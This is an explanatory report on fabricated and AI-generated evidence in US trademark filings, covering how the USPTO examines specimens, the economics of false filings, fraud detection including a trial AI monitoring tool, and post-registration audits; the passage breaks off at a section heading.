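# Synthetic evidence and the integrity of registries that rely on submitted proof

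## What registries ask applicants to prove, and why some fabricate it

A public register is an official list of claims that an office, the registry, has accepted, such as who owns a brand name, directs a company or holds title to a piece of land. People rely on the list so that they do not have to check each claim themselves, but the registry often checks less than they might suppose. An applicant submits a signed statement and some evidence. An official reads both and, on finding nothing wrong, enters the claim in the register, usually without visiting the shop or the land.

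A trademark register lists the words, logos and other signs that identify whose goods customers are buying, and in the United States most applicants prove their claim with a picture of the sign in use. A company register lists companies with their directors and addresses, based largely on forms submitted by the people behind them. A land register lists the owner of each parcel and the mortgages on it, based on deeds and other signed documents. All three are vulnerable to false proof. Generative models, programs that produce new images, documents and web pages on request, have made many kinds of proof easier to produce, whether or not what it shows is true.

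False proof is easiest to study in US trademarks, partly because the United States demands evidence that other countries do not. Many countries register a trademark without any proof that the owner uses it, according to *Stronger Fraud Risk Management Could Improve the Integrity of the Trademark System* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), which had about 3 million registrations at the end of 2022, generally asks to see the mark on something for sale.

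### One US application, from filing to renewal

A small firm that sells T-shirts online under an invented name does not have to register the name, since US law gives some protection to unregistered marks too. If the firm does apply, the legal test is "use in commerce". USPTO's *Use in Commerce*, a chapter of the manual that its examiners follow, sets out the statutory definition, which requires genuine use in the ordinary course of trade and excludes use "made merely to reserve a right in a mark". For goods, the mark must appear on the goods, their packaging, their tags or a sales display, and the owner must sell or transport the goods in commerce that Congress can regulate. Congress added the words about ordinary trade in 1988 to stop companies from making token sales only to hold a name. The test remains fairly easy for a real business to meet. In one case in the manual, a federal appeals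 court found use in commerce in a church's sale of two hats to a buyer from another state.

The firm lists its goods and assigns each to one of 45 international classes, such as Class 25 for clothing. It pays a fee, which has started at $350 since January 2025, according to the USPTO's *Trademarks Data at a glance*. Then it supplies two kinds of proof.

One requirement is a signed statement. Under USPTO's *37 CFR 2.33*, the signer must state that the applicant believes it owns the mark, that the mark is in use in commerce, and that to the signer's knowledge nobody else has the right to use a confusingly similar one. The signer does not have to swear to this before an official. The standard declaration, which FindLaw reproduces, takes the place of an oath and carries a warning that wilful false statements can bring a fine or imprisonment and jeopardise the registration.

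The other is the specimen of use, a sample of the mark as customers see it. USPTO accepts, for example, a photograph of a label sewn into the neckband of a T-shirt, or a screenshot of a web page that sells the goods if the applicant gives the web address and the date of capture. It does not accept printer's proofs, mockups, digitally altered images or drafts of a website. The firm must submit one specimen for each class, and GAO points out that the applicant chooses which item in the class to show. If the firm claims T-shirts, hats, belts and socks, it can submit a photograph of one T-shirt, and its signature is the only evidence for the other three.

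An examining attorney, a lawyer on the USPTO's staff, then reviews the application. The average wait for this first review was 4.45 months in the first half of fiscal year 2026, according to USPTO's *Reducing trademark pendency, improving processing* (2026). The attorney searches for earlier marks that customers might confuse with the new one and looks at the specimen, but mostly doesn't check whether the firm really sells T-shirts unless something in the file prompts a request for more evidence. The examiners' manual makes the applicant and the applicant's lawyer responsible for that, and tells examiners that they will normally accept the signed claim of use without investigation. Another part of the manual, USPTO's *TMEP 904.04(a)(iii)* (2024), tells them to check each specimen for signs that it was digitally created, altered or mocked up.

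An applicant whose specimen fails can try again. According to USPTO's *Application based on use of your trademark in commerce*, the examiner sends a letter with the reasons for refusal, and the applicant has three months to answer, or six for an extra fee. The applicant may submit a substitute specimen with a new declaration that it was in use by the filing date, or change the application to one based on intent to use the mark and prove the use later.

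If the examiner finds no remaining objection, the USPTO publishes the mark in its weekly online *Official Gazette*. Anyone who expects the registration to harm their business then has 30 days to oppose it before the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, a panel of administrative judges. This is the first chance for people who know the market to object as of right, but opposing a mark is expensive. *Fake Trademark Specimens* (Beebe and Fromer, 2020) cites a study that put the average cost at between $100,000 and $325,000. Few small firms would spend that on a name they could still avoid. If no one opposes the mark, the USPTO registers it about three months after publication.

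The USPTO then normally asks for nothing more until the firm's first maintenance filing, due between the fifth and sixth years after registration. The firm must again declare that the mark is in use and send a specimen for each class. It must do the same every ten years, when it also applies for renewal. If it misses a deadline and the six-month grace period that follows, the USPTO cancels the registration. A false entry that survives examination and publication can therefore stand for five years or more, supported by one image.

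Applicants who rely on a foreign registration or apply through the international Madrid Protocol system declare a genuine intention to use the mark and send no specimen until the first maintenance filing. Beebe and Fromer count about 21,000 such applications in 2016, out of some 385,000.

### Overclaiming, fabricated evidence and synthetic evidence

An entry can be wrong even when the evidence is authentic. The T-shirt firm may submit a real photograph but also list hats and belts, because it hopes to sell them next year or because its lawyer thinks a longer list gives wider protection. This overclaiming is probably the most common fault on the US register. GAO estimates that more than 1 million registrations may include goods or services that the owner does not sell under the mark, and USPTO officials trace many of these to an old habit of claiming too much, both in the United States and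 abroad. Some applicants come from countries that never ask for proof of use, and others are Americans who do not know the rule.

Fabricated evidence is evidence that someone has made or altered to show something false. GAO reproduces several images from the USPTO's files that show the same flashlight with different logos. Some filers go further and build specimen farms, websites that look like shops but exist only to supply pages for use as specimens. None of this requires advanced technology. Beebe and Fromer describe an application that showed a garment with a hanging tag for the mark ROOZOOE, while the name CHANEL ran repeatedly down the sleeves. Anyone could have made that specimen by attaching a printed tag to a jacket and taking an ordinary photograph, with no need to edit the image.

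Synthetic evidence is an image, document or web page that a generative model produced in whole or in part, and it may show something true. For example, the T-shirt firm might photograph a shirt it sells, with its real label, on a kitchen table and use a model to replace the table with a white background. The image would be partly synthetic, but the claim it supports would be accurate.

The USPTO's rules do not clearly settle whether a seller may submit a cleaned-up photograph of a product. Its public guidance lists digitally created or altered images among the specimens it refuses, with no exception for images that show something true. But a USPTO guide for examiners defines such specimens by the purpose for which someone created the image, and the examiners' manual discusses retouched product photographs separately. An honest seller could reasonably be unsure, though the penalty for guessing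 wrong is modest, since the seller can send another photograph.

The distinction matters for the choice of checks. Software that recognises generated images would flag the honest seller's white background and pass the ROOZOOE jacket, because an image's origin does not determine whether the claim is true. It would also miss overclaiming. USPTO investigators look at whether a violation was a simple mistake or an attempt to defraud, which bears on how the office should treat the filer, but a business searching the register for a free name meets the same obstacle in either case.

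### Why a false entry is worth having

Part of the value of registration is legal. Beebe and Fromer list its benefits as a presumption in court that the mark is valid and that the registrant owns it, nationwide priority from the date of application, possible protection from many challenges after five years, and access to fixed damages against counterfeiters. The priority date is the most useful of these to someone who has sold nothing. Such an applicant can get an early date honestly by filing an application based on intent to use, but this requires a genuine intention to use the mark and, eventually, a real specimen. Beebe and Fromer think that applicants everywhere face the temptation to skip those steps, and that it would outlast any particular wave of foreign filings.

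Online marketplaces give applicants another motive. Academics told GAO that e-commerce sites had set up initiatives that encourage sellers to obtain US registrations, which give access to American customers. These sellers may care little about the name itself, which could help explain marks such as KXCFCYS and KJAHSLK. Beebe and Fromer found these among clothing applications from China, although they accept that some Amazon sellers trade under such names. An unpronounceable string is also less likely to resemble an earlier mark, which is an advantage at the registry.

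USPTO officials told GAO about "filing mills," companies that submit thousands of applications for marks that are not in use and sell the registrations to sellers who want to reach the US market. USPTO investigators look for these marks on trademark auction sites, among other places.

Public money is the motive that has drawn the most attention. According to Beebe and Fromer, some regional governments in China paid citizens about $800 for each US trademark registration they obtained, when the USPTO charged less than $300 for an application based on use. Starting to sell goods in the United States would have cost an applicant many times the difference, but an applicant who submitted an altered photograph instead could keep it. Josh Gerben, the trademark attorney whose account they draw on, calculated that two registrations a month would provide a full-time income, given a median monthly income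 in China of around $1,000.

It is harder to say how much of the surge the subsidies caused. Applications from China rose from 42 in 1985 to 51,312 in 2017, or 10.5% of all US filings. A 2021 USPTO report, cited by GAO, found that fraudulent applications from China surged after some Chinese cities began paying subsidies. That timing suggests the subsidies contributed, but real trade was growing too. Beebe and Fromer cite a press report that almost half of Amazon's top sellers were in China. They also estimate that 40% to 67% of the Chinese applications filed in 2017 for clothing alone contained fabricated specimens, depending on whether nonsense names count as a sign of fraud, which makes it difficult to attribute the whole increase to honest business.

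### What false entries cost other applicants

A registered mark blocks later marks that customers might confuse with it, even if its owner sells nothing. According to a 2012 USPTO rule notice quoted by Beebe and Fromer, a business that finds a similar mark on the register may change its plans, pay someone to investigate whether the mark is in use, or take legal action to have it removed. If the mark is not in use, that expense is wasted.

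Good names are already scarce. In earlier work, Beebe and Fromer found that three-quarters of the words in everyday American English, weighted by how often people say them, were identical to a registered or claimed trademark. They also found that applicants who filed only once between 1985 and 2016, a rough stand-in for small businesses, had 67.6% of their applications reach publication, compared with 78.9% for everyone else. They note that scarcity is only one possible reason for the gap, since small firms also have less legal help. Most of the scarcity must come from marks that are in use, but false entries add to it by an amount nobody has measured. Small firms probably bear a large share of the added burden, because trademark attorneys told GAO that small firms rarely contest a mark and may choose another name instead.

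Applicants also wait longer. GAO reports that the number of new applications awaiting a first review rose from 139,674 in the first quarter of 2020 to 539,477 in the first quarter of 2023. (These USPTO figures count classes, so an application in three classes counts three times.) Over the same period, the average time to a final outcome rose from 9.4 to 14.3 months. Besides false filings, a sharp rise in domestic applications during the pandemic contributed to the delays, which USPTO officials attributed to people starting businesses. Fabricated specimens added more work than their number suggests because examiners had to stop and investigate suspicious files. The office eventually moved those files to a separate team so that other examiners could continue their reviews.

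This part of the harm has since eased. USPTO's *Trademark quality improves as inventory falls below 350,000* (2025) reports a backlog of 346,378 classes at the end of September 2025. In March 2026, according to USPTO's *Trademarks breaks record in production* (2026), examiners dealt with 103,730 classes while 83,577 new ones arrived. The backlog shrank because examiners worked faster, even though filings kept rising. Faster examination does not remove the false entries already on the register.

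Beebe and Fromer repeat fellow legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet's warning that a trademark register open to gaming could break down much as land registration did before the 2008 financial crisis. That seems some way off for trademarks, but it shows what is at stake in any register of this type, since people who stop trusting the register must go back to checking every claim themselves.

### When a false filing pays

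A short inequality captures the false filer's choice. Let *V* be the value of the entry to the filer, *d* the chance that somebody catches the filing, *S* the penalty if they do, *f* the registry's fee and *c* the cost of fabricating the evidence. The filer expects to gain if

(1 − *d*)*V* − *dS* − *f* − *c* > 0.

The filer gains *V* only if the filing escapes detection and incurs *S* only if it is caught. Either way, the filer loses the fee *f* and the cost of fabrication *c*, since the USPTO generally keeps the fee when it refuses an application. The filer therefore expects to gain only if *d*, the probability of detection, is less than (*V* − *f* − *c*) / (*V* + *S*).

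Suppose an entry is worth $1,000, the filing fee is $350, fabricating the evidence costs $50, and there is no penalty for being caught. All of these figures except the fee are illustrative. The filer spends $400 for a chance at $1,000, so filing is profitable on average if the chance of being caught is below 60%. Someone who files a hundred such applications spends $40,000 and recovers it if forty succeed.

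*S* is set at zero because it counts only the money penalty that the registry itself can impose, and GAO reports that the USPTO has no power to impose civil fines. The declaration warns of imprisonment, but the USPTO cannot prosecute anyone either. It can refer a case to the Department of Justice, which decides whether to bring charges. A filer within reach of American prosecutors therefore faces a risk beyond *S*, though that risk may be very small for one who works abroad under a false name.

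The threshold is sensitive to *V*. With the old Chinese subsidy of $800, a fee of $300 and the same $50 fabrication cost, the filer breaks even at a detection rate of about 56%. If a marketplace seller would pay $3,000 for a registration (again an invented figure), the break-even rate at today's fee rises to 87%, a share of false filings that few offices could catch.

The inequality also leaves out timing. A filer who collects a subsidy on registration, or sells the entry a month later, may have the money long before the first maintenance filing is due. If the registry cancels the entry in its sixth year, the loss falls on whoever owns it by then. For these filers, *d* should include only the chance of detection before they are paid, mostly during examination. A seller who needs the registration year after year has more to lose from later checks.

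The inequality also does not describe people who overclaim in good faith. A higher *c* would not affect them, because they fabricate nothing and an extra item in a class they have already paid for usually adds little or nothing to the fee.

Each control available to a registry changes one or more of these quantities, and some controls also burden honest applicants. For example, raising the fee *f* by $200 would lower the threshold in the base example from 60% to 40%. But applicants filed more than 824,000 classes in fiscal year 2025, so if the increase applied to each class and filings held steady, it would cost them about $165 million a year, most of it presumably paid by honest businesses.

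## How examiners detect fabricated evidence when it is filed

Someone who files false evidence only to sell the registration, or to collect a subsidy for it, is most at risk of being caught during examination. An examining attorney checks the image for signs of tampering, may compare it with other images, and considers whether the mark and the goods make commercial sense. A separate USPTO team looks for patterns across accounts, payments and filing times, which an examiner could not see in a single file.

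### Signs within one image

According to Beebe and Fromer, the USPTO first objected in 2012 that a specimen was digitally altered. Examiners raised the objection against 180 of the applications filed in 2015, 3,473 of those filed in 2016 and 9,252 of those filed in 2017, about 2% of that year's applications. Part of the rise probably reflects examiners learning to look for altered specimens.

The signs of fabrication are mostly crude. The USPTO's guides for examiners mention pixelation around the mark, labels roughly applied to plain boxes, and marks that do not suit the product's material, according to *USPTO Should Improve Controls over Examination of Trademark Filings* (2021), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Commerce, the USPTO's parent department. In one file reproduced in the audit, the mark did not follow the product's contour and seemed to float above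 it.

Examiners can spot other signs by looking closely at the application. Beebe and Fromer found that the USPTO had registered CYCLING STARS although the product in the application read "Cyling Stars", and MAXSOFT although the application's two photographs showed different styles of collar label.

Examiners could inspect specimens more closely, but production targets limit the time they can give each file. The trademark attorney Eric Perrott, in *Doctored Trademark Specimens at the USPTO* (2018), describes checks for lighting anomalies and traces of resizing, and calls such work expensive, slow and dependent on special skills. He expected examiners to respond by refusing more specimens on suspicion, which would also affect some honest applicants. These checks can't detect a false tag attached to a real jacket if the photograph is unaltered.

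### Matches with other images

An examiner who cannot tell whether someone edited a photograph may still be able to find the original with a reverse image search, which looks for the same or similar pictures online. Beebe and Fromer searched for a photograph of boots submitted for the mark VANCOL and found the same boots on numerous websites. The examiner had not objected to the specimen, and the mark had registered. In another case, the search found the scarf from the applicant's photograph with Burberry branding. The examiner had already refused that specimen as altered but had not found the match.

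Perrott thought reverse image search worked well against doctored stock photographs and less well against doctored copies of earlier specimens. The obvious place to look for those earlier specimens is the USPTO's own files. Beebe and Fromer found two applications, for FAYALEQ and SWTDDY, with almost the same photograph. The USPTO registered the first mark in 2017. It objected seven times to the specimen in the second application, then registered that mark too.

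Academics suggested to GAO that software could compare each new specimen with all earlier ones, because the same photograph can reach different examiners, who do not specialise by type of goods. USPTO officials replied that they had explored software to analyse every incoming image, but that it became ineffective once applicants sent pictures of fake storefronts or altered their images slightly. They also said other markers of fraud were more reliable and easier to detect on a large scale. Examiners can still run a reverse search on an image that looks suspicious.

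A match alone does not prove fabrication. Many small sellers put their own labels on generic factory goods, so the same product can legitimately appear online under several names. An identical photograph is stronger evidence than an identical product, though a seller might also reuse the factory's picture.

### Marks and goods that make little sense

Some applications look odd before anyone opens the image. Perrott noticed that the suspicious filings of 2017 and 2018 often had a string of random letters as the mark. The list of goods can also be odd, and one academic gave GAO the example of a single brand for fire extinguishers, eyeglasses and computer software.

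The examiners' manual lets an examiner ask for more specimens when the range of goods is wide or the goods are unrelated, but it does not define "wide". A USPTO official told the Office of Inspector General that examiners seldom use this power. The auditors found one examiner who had used it on a list of ordinary clothing, and another who had not used it on a list that included acid hydrometers, MP3 players and sunglasses.

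The auditors also visited the websites for 204 approved applications whose specimen was a web page and looked for the other goods listed in each application. In 117 cases (about 57%), at least one was missing. The owner might sell the missing goods elsewhere, so this does not prove a false claim, but the check takes little skill and can expose overclaiming.

### A random sample of clothing applications

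Beebe and Fromer provide the best measure of how much examiners miss. They randomly sampled 365 of the 6,752 applications that came from China in 2017, claimed use in commerce and covered only clothing. They then checked every specimen for twelve signs of fabrication.

| Sign | Applications (of 365) | Counted in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities in the image that suggest digital alteration | 95 | Yes |
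| Image matches one online or in USPTO files under another mark | 46 | Yes |
| Mark is an unpronounceable nonsense word | 162 | Yes |
| Irregular tag, such as one placed over another | 11 | Yes |
| Foreign price or delivery address | 5 | Yes |
| Another company's mark on the product | 19 | Yes |
| Misspelled mark | 2 | Yes |
| Branding card not attached to the product | not reported | Yes |
| Screenshot of an online shop | 55 | No |
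| Hanging tag | 202 | No |
| Sticker | 17 | No |
| Collar label | 119 | No |

Honest sellers' applications can also show the last four signs, so Beebe and Fromer treated those only as reasons to look further. They counted an application as probably fraudulent if it showed any of the first eight, and 244 of the 365 did (66.9%). Examiners had refused only 49 of the 365 (13.4%) for an altered or manipulated specimen. The refusal rate on this ground for all 6,752 applications was 13.3%, which suggests the sample was representative. The sampling error is about five percentage points either way.

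The larger uncertainty is whether the signs indicate fabrication. Some honest sellers use nonsense names, so Beebe and Fromer give a second estimate, without that sign, of 145 applications, or 39.7%.

In their totals, 162 applications had a nonsense word, 145 had some other counted sign and 244 had one or both, so 63 had both. That means 39% of the applications with nonsense words showed another sign of fabrication, compared with 40% (82) of the 203 with ordinary marks. If nonsense words were a good guide to fabrication, the first figure should be clearly higher. Applicants with nonsense names may have been better at hiding their work, but the simpler explanation is that the name is little help to an examiner judging the specimen. The lower estimate is therefore safer, though it too could include some honest sellers and must miss any fabrication good enough to show no sign.

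Beebe and Fromer write that 59.8% of the 244 flagged applications proceeded to publication and that "38.9% then proceeded to registration". The 38.9% is a share of all 244 applications, not just the 146 that were published, because 95 out of 244 gives 38.9% and no whole number out of 146 does. So about 65% of the published applications registered. In the narrower group of 145 applications, 65 reached publication and 35 registered, and the 24.1% registration rate is likewise a share of the whole group.

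Only 45% of the narrower group reached publication, compared with 82% of the 99 applications whose sole sign was a nonsense word. The 82% figure is close to the ordinary rate for US applications. Examiners seem to have blocked many files with visible defects, sometimes citing other reasons, and let through those without such defects.

Perrott reports that such filers generally used the cheapest form, at $225 per class. With the $50 fabrication cost assumed earlier and an $800 subsidy for each registration, a filer breaks even when about 34% of applications succeed. The wider group's success rate was slightly above that, and the narrower group's was below it. Examination in 2017 may already have come close to making crude subsidy filings unprofitable, if the subsidy was all the filer stood to gain.

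### From clothing to all applications

Applicants in China filed 42,728 use-based applications across all classes in 2017. Beebe and Fromer apply the fraud rate for clothing to all of them and estimate that about 28,585 were fraudulent, or 14.0% of all use-based applications the USPTO received that year. Excluding nonsense words, the estimate is 16,963, or 8.3%. They make clear that these estimates hold only if clothing is representative of the other classes.

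The group they sampled was 16% of the Chinese use-based total, and they did not choose it to be typical. They picked clothing because it is a large class, and single-class applications because those are cheaper and so likely to attract fraudulent filers. If the rate in the other 84% were half as high, the 14.0% would fall to about 8%, and the 8.3% to about 5%.

The USPTO's own refusals, however, suggest that clothing was not unusually bad. Among applications filed from 2012 to 2017 that received digital-alteration refusals, 71% were Chinese. If that share held for the 9,252 such applications filed in 2017, about 6,600 came from China. That is roughly 15% of the Chinese use-based total, slightly above the 13.3% for clothing. But refusals reflect only what examiners noticed, and a false photograph of a phone charger may be easier or harder to spot than one of a shirt. The study seems to support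 a range of 5% to 14%, for Chinese applications only.

### What examiners approved in 2019 and 2020

The Office of Inspector General checked the specimens in 448 approved applications, filed between October 2019 and April 2020, against the USPTO's list of signs of fabrication and two more signs from Beebe and Fromer. It found at least one sign in 167 applications, or 37%, and more than one in 78. The most common sign, found in 82 applications, was that the same goods appeared elsewhere under another brand. After discussing specific examples with three USPTO managing attorneys, the auditors concluded that their reading of the signs was reasonable, but noted that the judgments are partly subjective.

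The auditors warn against generalising the 37% to the whole register, because they chose the files by filing date, legal basis and country of origin. Nearly a third of the sample were applications that an examiner had first refused as altered or mocked up, a far higher share than in ordinary filings.

The audit included 140 applications that examiners had refused and then approved after the applicant sent a new specimen or more documents. In 41 of them, or 29%, the new material also appeared altered or mocked up. Because refused applicants can send new evidence, the number of refusals overstates how often false claims fail.

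The auditors also found that the outcome depended on which examiner reviewed the application. Across examiners, the share of applications refused for altered or mocked-up specimens ranged from 0% to 20%. Some of that variation could come from the mix of files each examiner received, but the auditors also found examiners reaching opposite decisions on nearly identical evidence. When one applicant submitted similar tags in two applications, one examiner refused the first because the label looked temporary, and another approved the second. In a different case, an examiner refused a web page because it showed very little stock, although a USPTO official told the auditors that low stock should count as evidence of use.

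The USPTO has a rule that should reduce this. The first ten applications that an applicant files within three months should go to one examiner, who may also pick up later ones. The rule works only if the applicant writes its name the same way each time. The USPTO accepted all the auditors' recommendations, including clearer guidance on checking web pages and better coordination on applicants with several files.

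### Tips from outsiders

Competitors know the market better than an examiner does and can spot a product that nobody sells. In March 2018 the USPTO opened an email address where anyone could send evidence that a specimen copied an existing image. They had to send it before the 30-day publication period ended. Beebe and Fromer expected the scheme to help little because the deadline gave outsiders very little time.

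Congress then put an older procedure, the letter of protest, into law. For $50, anyone can send the USPTO evidence about a pending application, and since December 2021 that can include evidence that the mark is not in use. If USPTO staff consider the evidence relevant, they pass it to the examiner.

GAO counted 122 letters alleging non-use, each costing $50 to file, between 29 December 2021 and 27 June 2023. The USPTO passed 58 to examiners, who refused registration on that evidence in 18 cases and did not refuse it on that basis in 22. In the rest, the applicant had abandoned the application or the examiner had yet to decide. About one in seven of all the letters led to a refusal, as did nearly half of those on which an examiner reached a decision.

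Only 42 of the 3,811 protest letters in fiscal year 2022 (1.1%) alleged non-use, though the USPTO did not yet accept that ground for the first two months of the year. Attorneys told GAO that the letters are cheap and carry little risk, but one explained that non-use is hard to present. The evidence consists largely of searches that failed to find the mark in use, and the USPTO does not allow legal argument or persuasive language to explain what they mean. By contrast, a letter that alleges confusion with an earlier mark can simply show the two marks.

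The USPTO also has a general mailbox for reports of trademark scams. It received 13,178 reports in the first eight months of fiscal year 2026, according to *Fighting Back Against Trademark Scams* (2026), by the law firm Snell & Wilmer. The USPTO uses the mailbox to find filers who break its rules, but many reports concern criminals who pose as the USPTO to take money from applicants, so the total is a poor measure of how often outsiders report false specimens.

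### Why the fraud work moved to a separate team

When suspicious filings first surged, the USPTO told its examiners to report whatever looked wrong. Officials told GAO that the schemes became harder to recognise during examination, while the backlog grew and examiners worked less efficiently. The USPTO therefore chose the Register Protection Office to lead this work. The office began as a task force in 2019 and now removes suspicious applications from the examination queue.

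The team can see an applicant's whole filing history, while an examiner mostly sees one file. It can also act on many files at once. According to Snell & Wilmer's account of a USPTO webinar in May 2026, new software lets staff move large batches of suspected applications out of examination and place a public note in a thousand files within minutes. A case management system has replaced the team's spreadsheets.

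The USPTO gives up scrutiny of the individual specimen. Examiners are the only staff who look at every application, and officials told GAO that they did not want to assign them to fraud detection because the backlog could grow again. The USPTO is funded by fees, and most applicants want a quick answer. GAO concluded that the office had accepted some false entries in exchange for faster processing, without deciding how many it would tolerate. A careful filer with one false photograph and an ordinary account could pass both checks, since the examiner does not look closely and the team that searches for patterns would find none.

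The USPTO has since carried out both of GAO's recommendations, to assess its fraud risks regularly and to improve its data systems. According to GAO's record, the office finished a fraud risk assessment in June 2024 in which it defined its risk tolerance, and it plans to review the framework every year. GAO does not give the tolerance, so outsiders cannot compare it with the rates that Beebe and Fromer found.

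The team is also small for its task. In slides from March 2026, the USPTO (2026) listed three open attorney positions. It also reported sending 2,468 letters since October 2024 to prompt applicants to abandon suspicious applications, which suggests that the team prefers to avoid a full investigation where it can.

### Patterns across accounts, payments and filing times

A fabricator can easily change the photograph, the mark and the company name for every application, but changing who files, who pays and when is harder. The team therefore compares names, internet addresses, payment details and the data the filing system records about each submission across filings. Perrott noticed in 2018 that related applications typically arrived within hours of each other.

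In the Inspector General's audit, five attorneys had filed 20% of the applications that examiners suspected of containing altered or mocked-up specimens, but only 6% of all applications. An investigator who starts with those five will find suspect applications much faster than one who opens files at random. These figures do not show that the five attorneys knew about any fabrication.

For years the USPTO could search its trademark data for signs of fraud only after something else had drawn attention to a filer. Officials told GAO during its 2024 review that they could not screen incoming applications continuously because their data systems were outdated and did not work together. According to a later GAO update, the office finished a new analytics platform in March 2025. The platform takes in nearly all trademark transactions, updates daily and supplies data for models that predict which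 filings may be fraudulent.

A model of this sort learns from past filings, among which staff have marked those that proved fraudulent. It looks for combinations of features that the fraudulent filings share, such as the class of goods, the address, the date and the wording of the description, and then scores each new filing. Staff can only mark the frauds they have found, so the model may learn to treat filings from an undetected scheme as normal.

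In slides from April 2025, the USPTO described a future algorithm that would automatically send suspicious filings to its fraud team. Officials had warned GAO that they would need more resources to review and sanction the additional cases that better detection would find.

### The test of an AI monitor

The USPTO has also tried an AI tool, which it calls a digital "watchdog", that analyses submission data in real time. The USPTO reports that in a test run, the tool picked out the same top suspicious filers that the office had already identified as bad actors. The office presents this as validating the tool's accuracy.

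The tool found the worst known offenders, which is an encouraging first step, since a monitor that missed them would be useless. But the tool is meant to find filers that the staff have missed, and agreement with the staff's own list cannot show that it does. The most prolific offenders are also the easiest to detect, since a simple count of filings per account might find many of them. The USPTO also did not state in its notice how many honest accounts the tool flagged.

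The false positive rate matters because honest filers greatly outnumber fraudulent ones. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 500 of 50,000 accounts belong to fraudulent filers, and that a tool catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the honest accounts. It would flag 450 fraudulent accounts and 990 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be honest. If the tool wrongly flagged only 0.2%, the number of honest accounts flagged would fall to 99. The published test is consistent with either rate.

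A better test would run the tool on records up to some past date and count the flagged accounts that the team did not suspect at the time but that later proved fraudulent. The team could also investigate a mix of flagged and unflagged accounts without knowing which were which. That would take some weeks of staff time, but it would show both what the tool finds and what it gets wrong.

Later sources describe the tool in more detail but give no results. The March 2026 slides list a "filing behavior anomaly tool" as still in development. At the webinar on 27 May 2026, officials described what is probably the same tool, which analyses more than 40 attributes of an account and its submissions and flags unusual accounts for a person to review. Snell & Wilmer's account, published in July, contains no accuracy figures. GleanMark, a trademark software vendor, says a sudden burst of bulk applications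 from one account could trigger a flag. That would catch a filing firm rushing through applications, but it could also flag an honest law firm that files for a large client at the end of a quarter.

The USPTO is exploring a second tool, which would combine account, filing and credit card data into a risk score for each submission, but so far it has only asked companies what they could sell it. On 1 July 2026, it gave all examining attorneys access to Scout, a general AI assistant. USPTO's *Head of the class* lists summarising, data analysis, research and drafting among Scout's uses, but does not mention checking specimens.

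## Auditing entries that are already registered

Each year since November 2017, the USPTO has audited several thousand of the maintenance filings that keep entries on the register by asking the owners for more proof. These audits correct only a small part of the register, but they are the best available measure of how much of it is wrong.

### How an audit works

Suppose the T-shirt firm registered its name for T-shirts, hats, belts and socks, all in Class 25. In its first maintenance filing, it declares that it still uses the name on all four and sends a photograph of a T-shirt. Under the rules in USPTO's *Post Registration Audit Program*, the firm is now eligible for a random audit because it has four goods in one class, the minimum under this rule. A registration also qualifies if at least two of its classes each contain two or more goods or services.

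An audit examiner then names two more items in the class, say hats and belts, and asks for proof that the firm uses the name on each. The firm has at least six months to reply. It can send a photograph of a hat with its label, or a dated screenshot of a page that sells the belts. A hanging tag that names the goods can be enough on its own. The USPTO's examples of acceptable proof include a J.CREW tag for socks, with no socks in the picture. The firm must also sign another declaration, with the same warning about false statements. The USPTO refuses mockups and digitally altered images here too.

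If the proof for both items is good, the audit normally ends and the examiner doesn't ask for proof of the socks. If the firm has no proof for hats, it must delete them, and the examiner sends a second letter demanding proof for everything in the class that the firm has not yet proved. After a third letter, the examiner accepts no new evidence. The firm can then delete the unproved goods or petition the Director of the USPTO.

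An owner pays $250 per affected class each time it deletes goods during an audit, and sometimes a $100 surcharge. The USPTO introduced the deletion fee in January 2021 to encourage accuracy, according to its *New fee for certain requests to delete goods, services, or classes*. Deleting unused goods before making the maintenance filing is free. If the owner ignores an audit letter or does not pay, the USPTO cancels the whole registration, including goods it had not questioned.

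An audit relies on evidence that the owner selects and sends. An owner who fabricated one photograph can fabricate two more for the audit, and a printed tag is easier to fake than a hat. Audits therefore work best against owners who claimed too much but are unwilling to lie when asked about a particular item.

### What the random audits found

The USPTO first tried auditing registered trademarks in 2012, when it checked 500 registrations, according to the National Law Review's *Cutting the Dead Wood*. *USPTO to Target Fake Trademark Specimens of Use With Expanded Audit Program* (Klavins and Smith, 2024) reports that 51% of the owners could not show use for everything they had claimed. The office made the programme permanent in 2017.

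GAO counted 27,009 random audits from November 2017 to 27 June 2023. The USPTO cancelled the whole registration in 3,518 of them, and 10,919 ended with the deletion of at least one good or service. Both happened in 479 audits, for example when an owner deleted an item and then failed to pay the fee. In total, 13,958 audits (52%) had changed the register by then, and some recent ones were still open. The USPTO has no reliable count of the goods deleted, so it is unclear whether a typical owner lost one item or half the list.

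The office prefers to measure the deletion rate, the share of answered audits that end with at least one deletion. GAO leaves out audits that owners ignored, since the USPTO cancels those registrations whether or not the goods are on sale. GAO also leaves out audits begun after 27 June 2021, because some had not finished. The US government's fiscal year starts in October, so the first and fourth columns below each cover less than a full year.

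| Route to registration | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use-based | 51% | 51% | 48% | 44% | 49% |
| Madrid Protocol | 72% | 68% | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Paris Convention | 73% | 69% | 57% | 68% | 66% |
| All registrations | 57% | 55% | 52% | 49.5% | 53% |
| Answered audits | 2,180 | 4,386 | 4,517 | 2,730 | 13,813 |

"Use-based" here includes applicants who first declared an intention to use the mark and proved use before registration. The Paris Convention route is for owners who already hold a foreign registration for the same mark and goods. Applicants using the two treaty routes register without a specimen, so their higher deletion rates are unsurprising. GAO points out that such an owner can follow every rule when registering and still fail an audit.

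The overall rate fell by 7.6 percentage points in three years, far more than chance would explain in samples of this size. GAO takes the fall as a sign that the register is slowly improving, but roughly a quarter of it came from a change in who was audited. Use-based registrations, which have lower rates, rose from 72% of the answered audits in 2018 to 79% in 2021. With the 2018 mix, the 2021 rate would have been about 51%. The rest of the fall came mainly from use-based owners, whose rate fell from 51% to 44%. The Madrid rate barely moved.

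These audits also cover older registrations than their dates suggest. The first maintenance filing comes at least five years after registration, so every entry audited by June 2021 had been registered by June 2016. The surge of suspicious filings that Beebe and Fromer studied in 2017 came too late to be included. Officials told GAO that false and inaccurate claims on the register came partly from a recent influx of applications that owners meant to hold for later use. They may well be right, but the audits in the table provide almost no evidence on this point.

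### Are more than a million registrations inaccurate?

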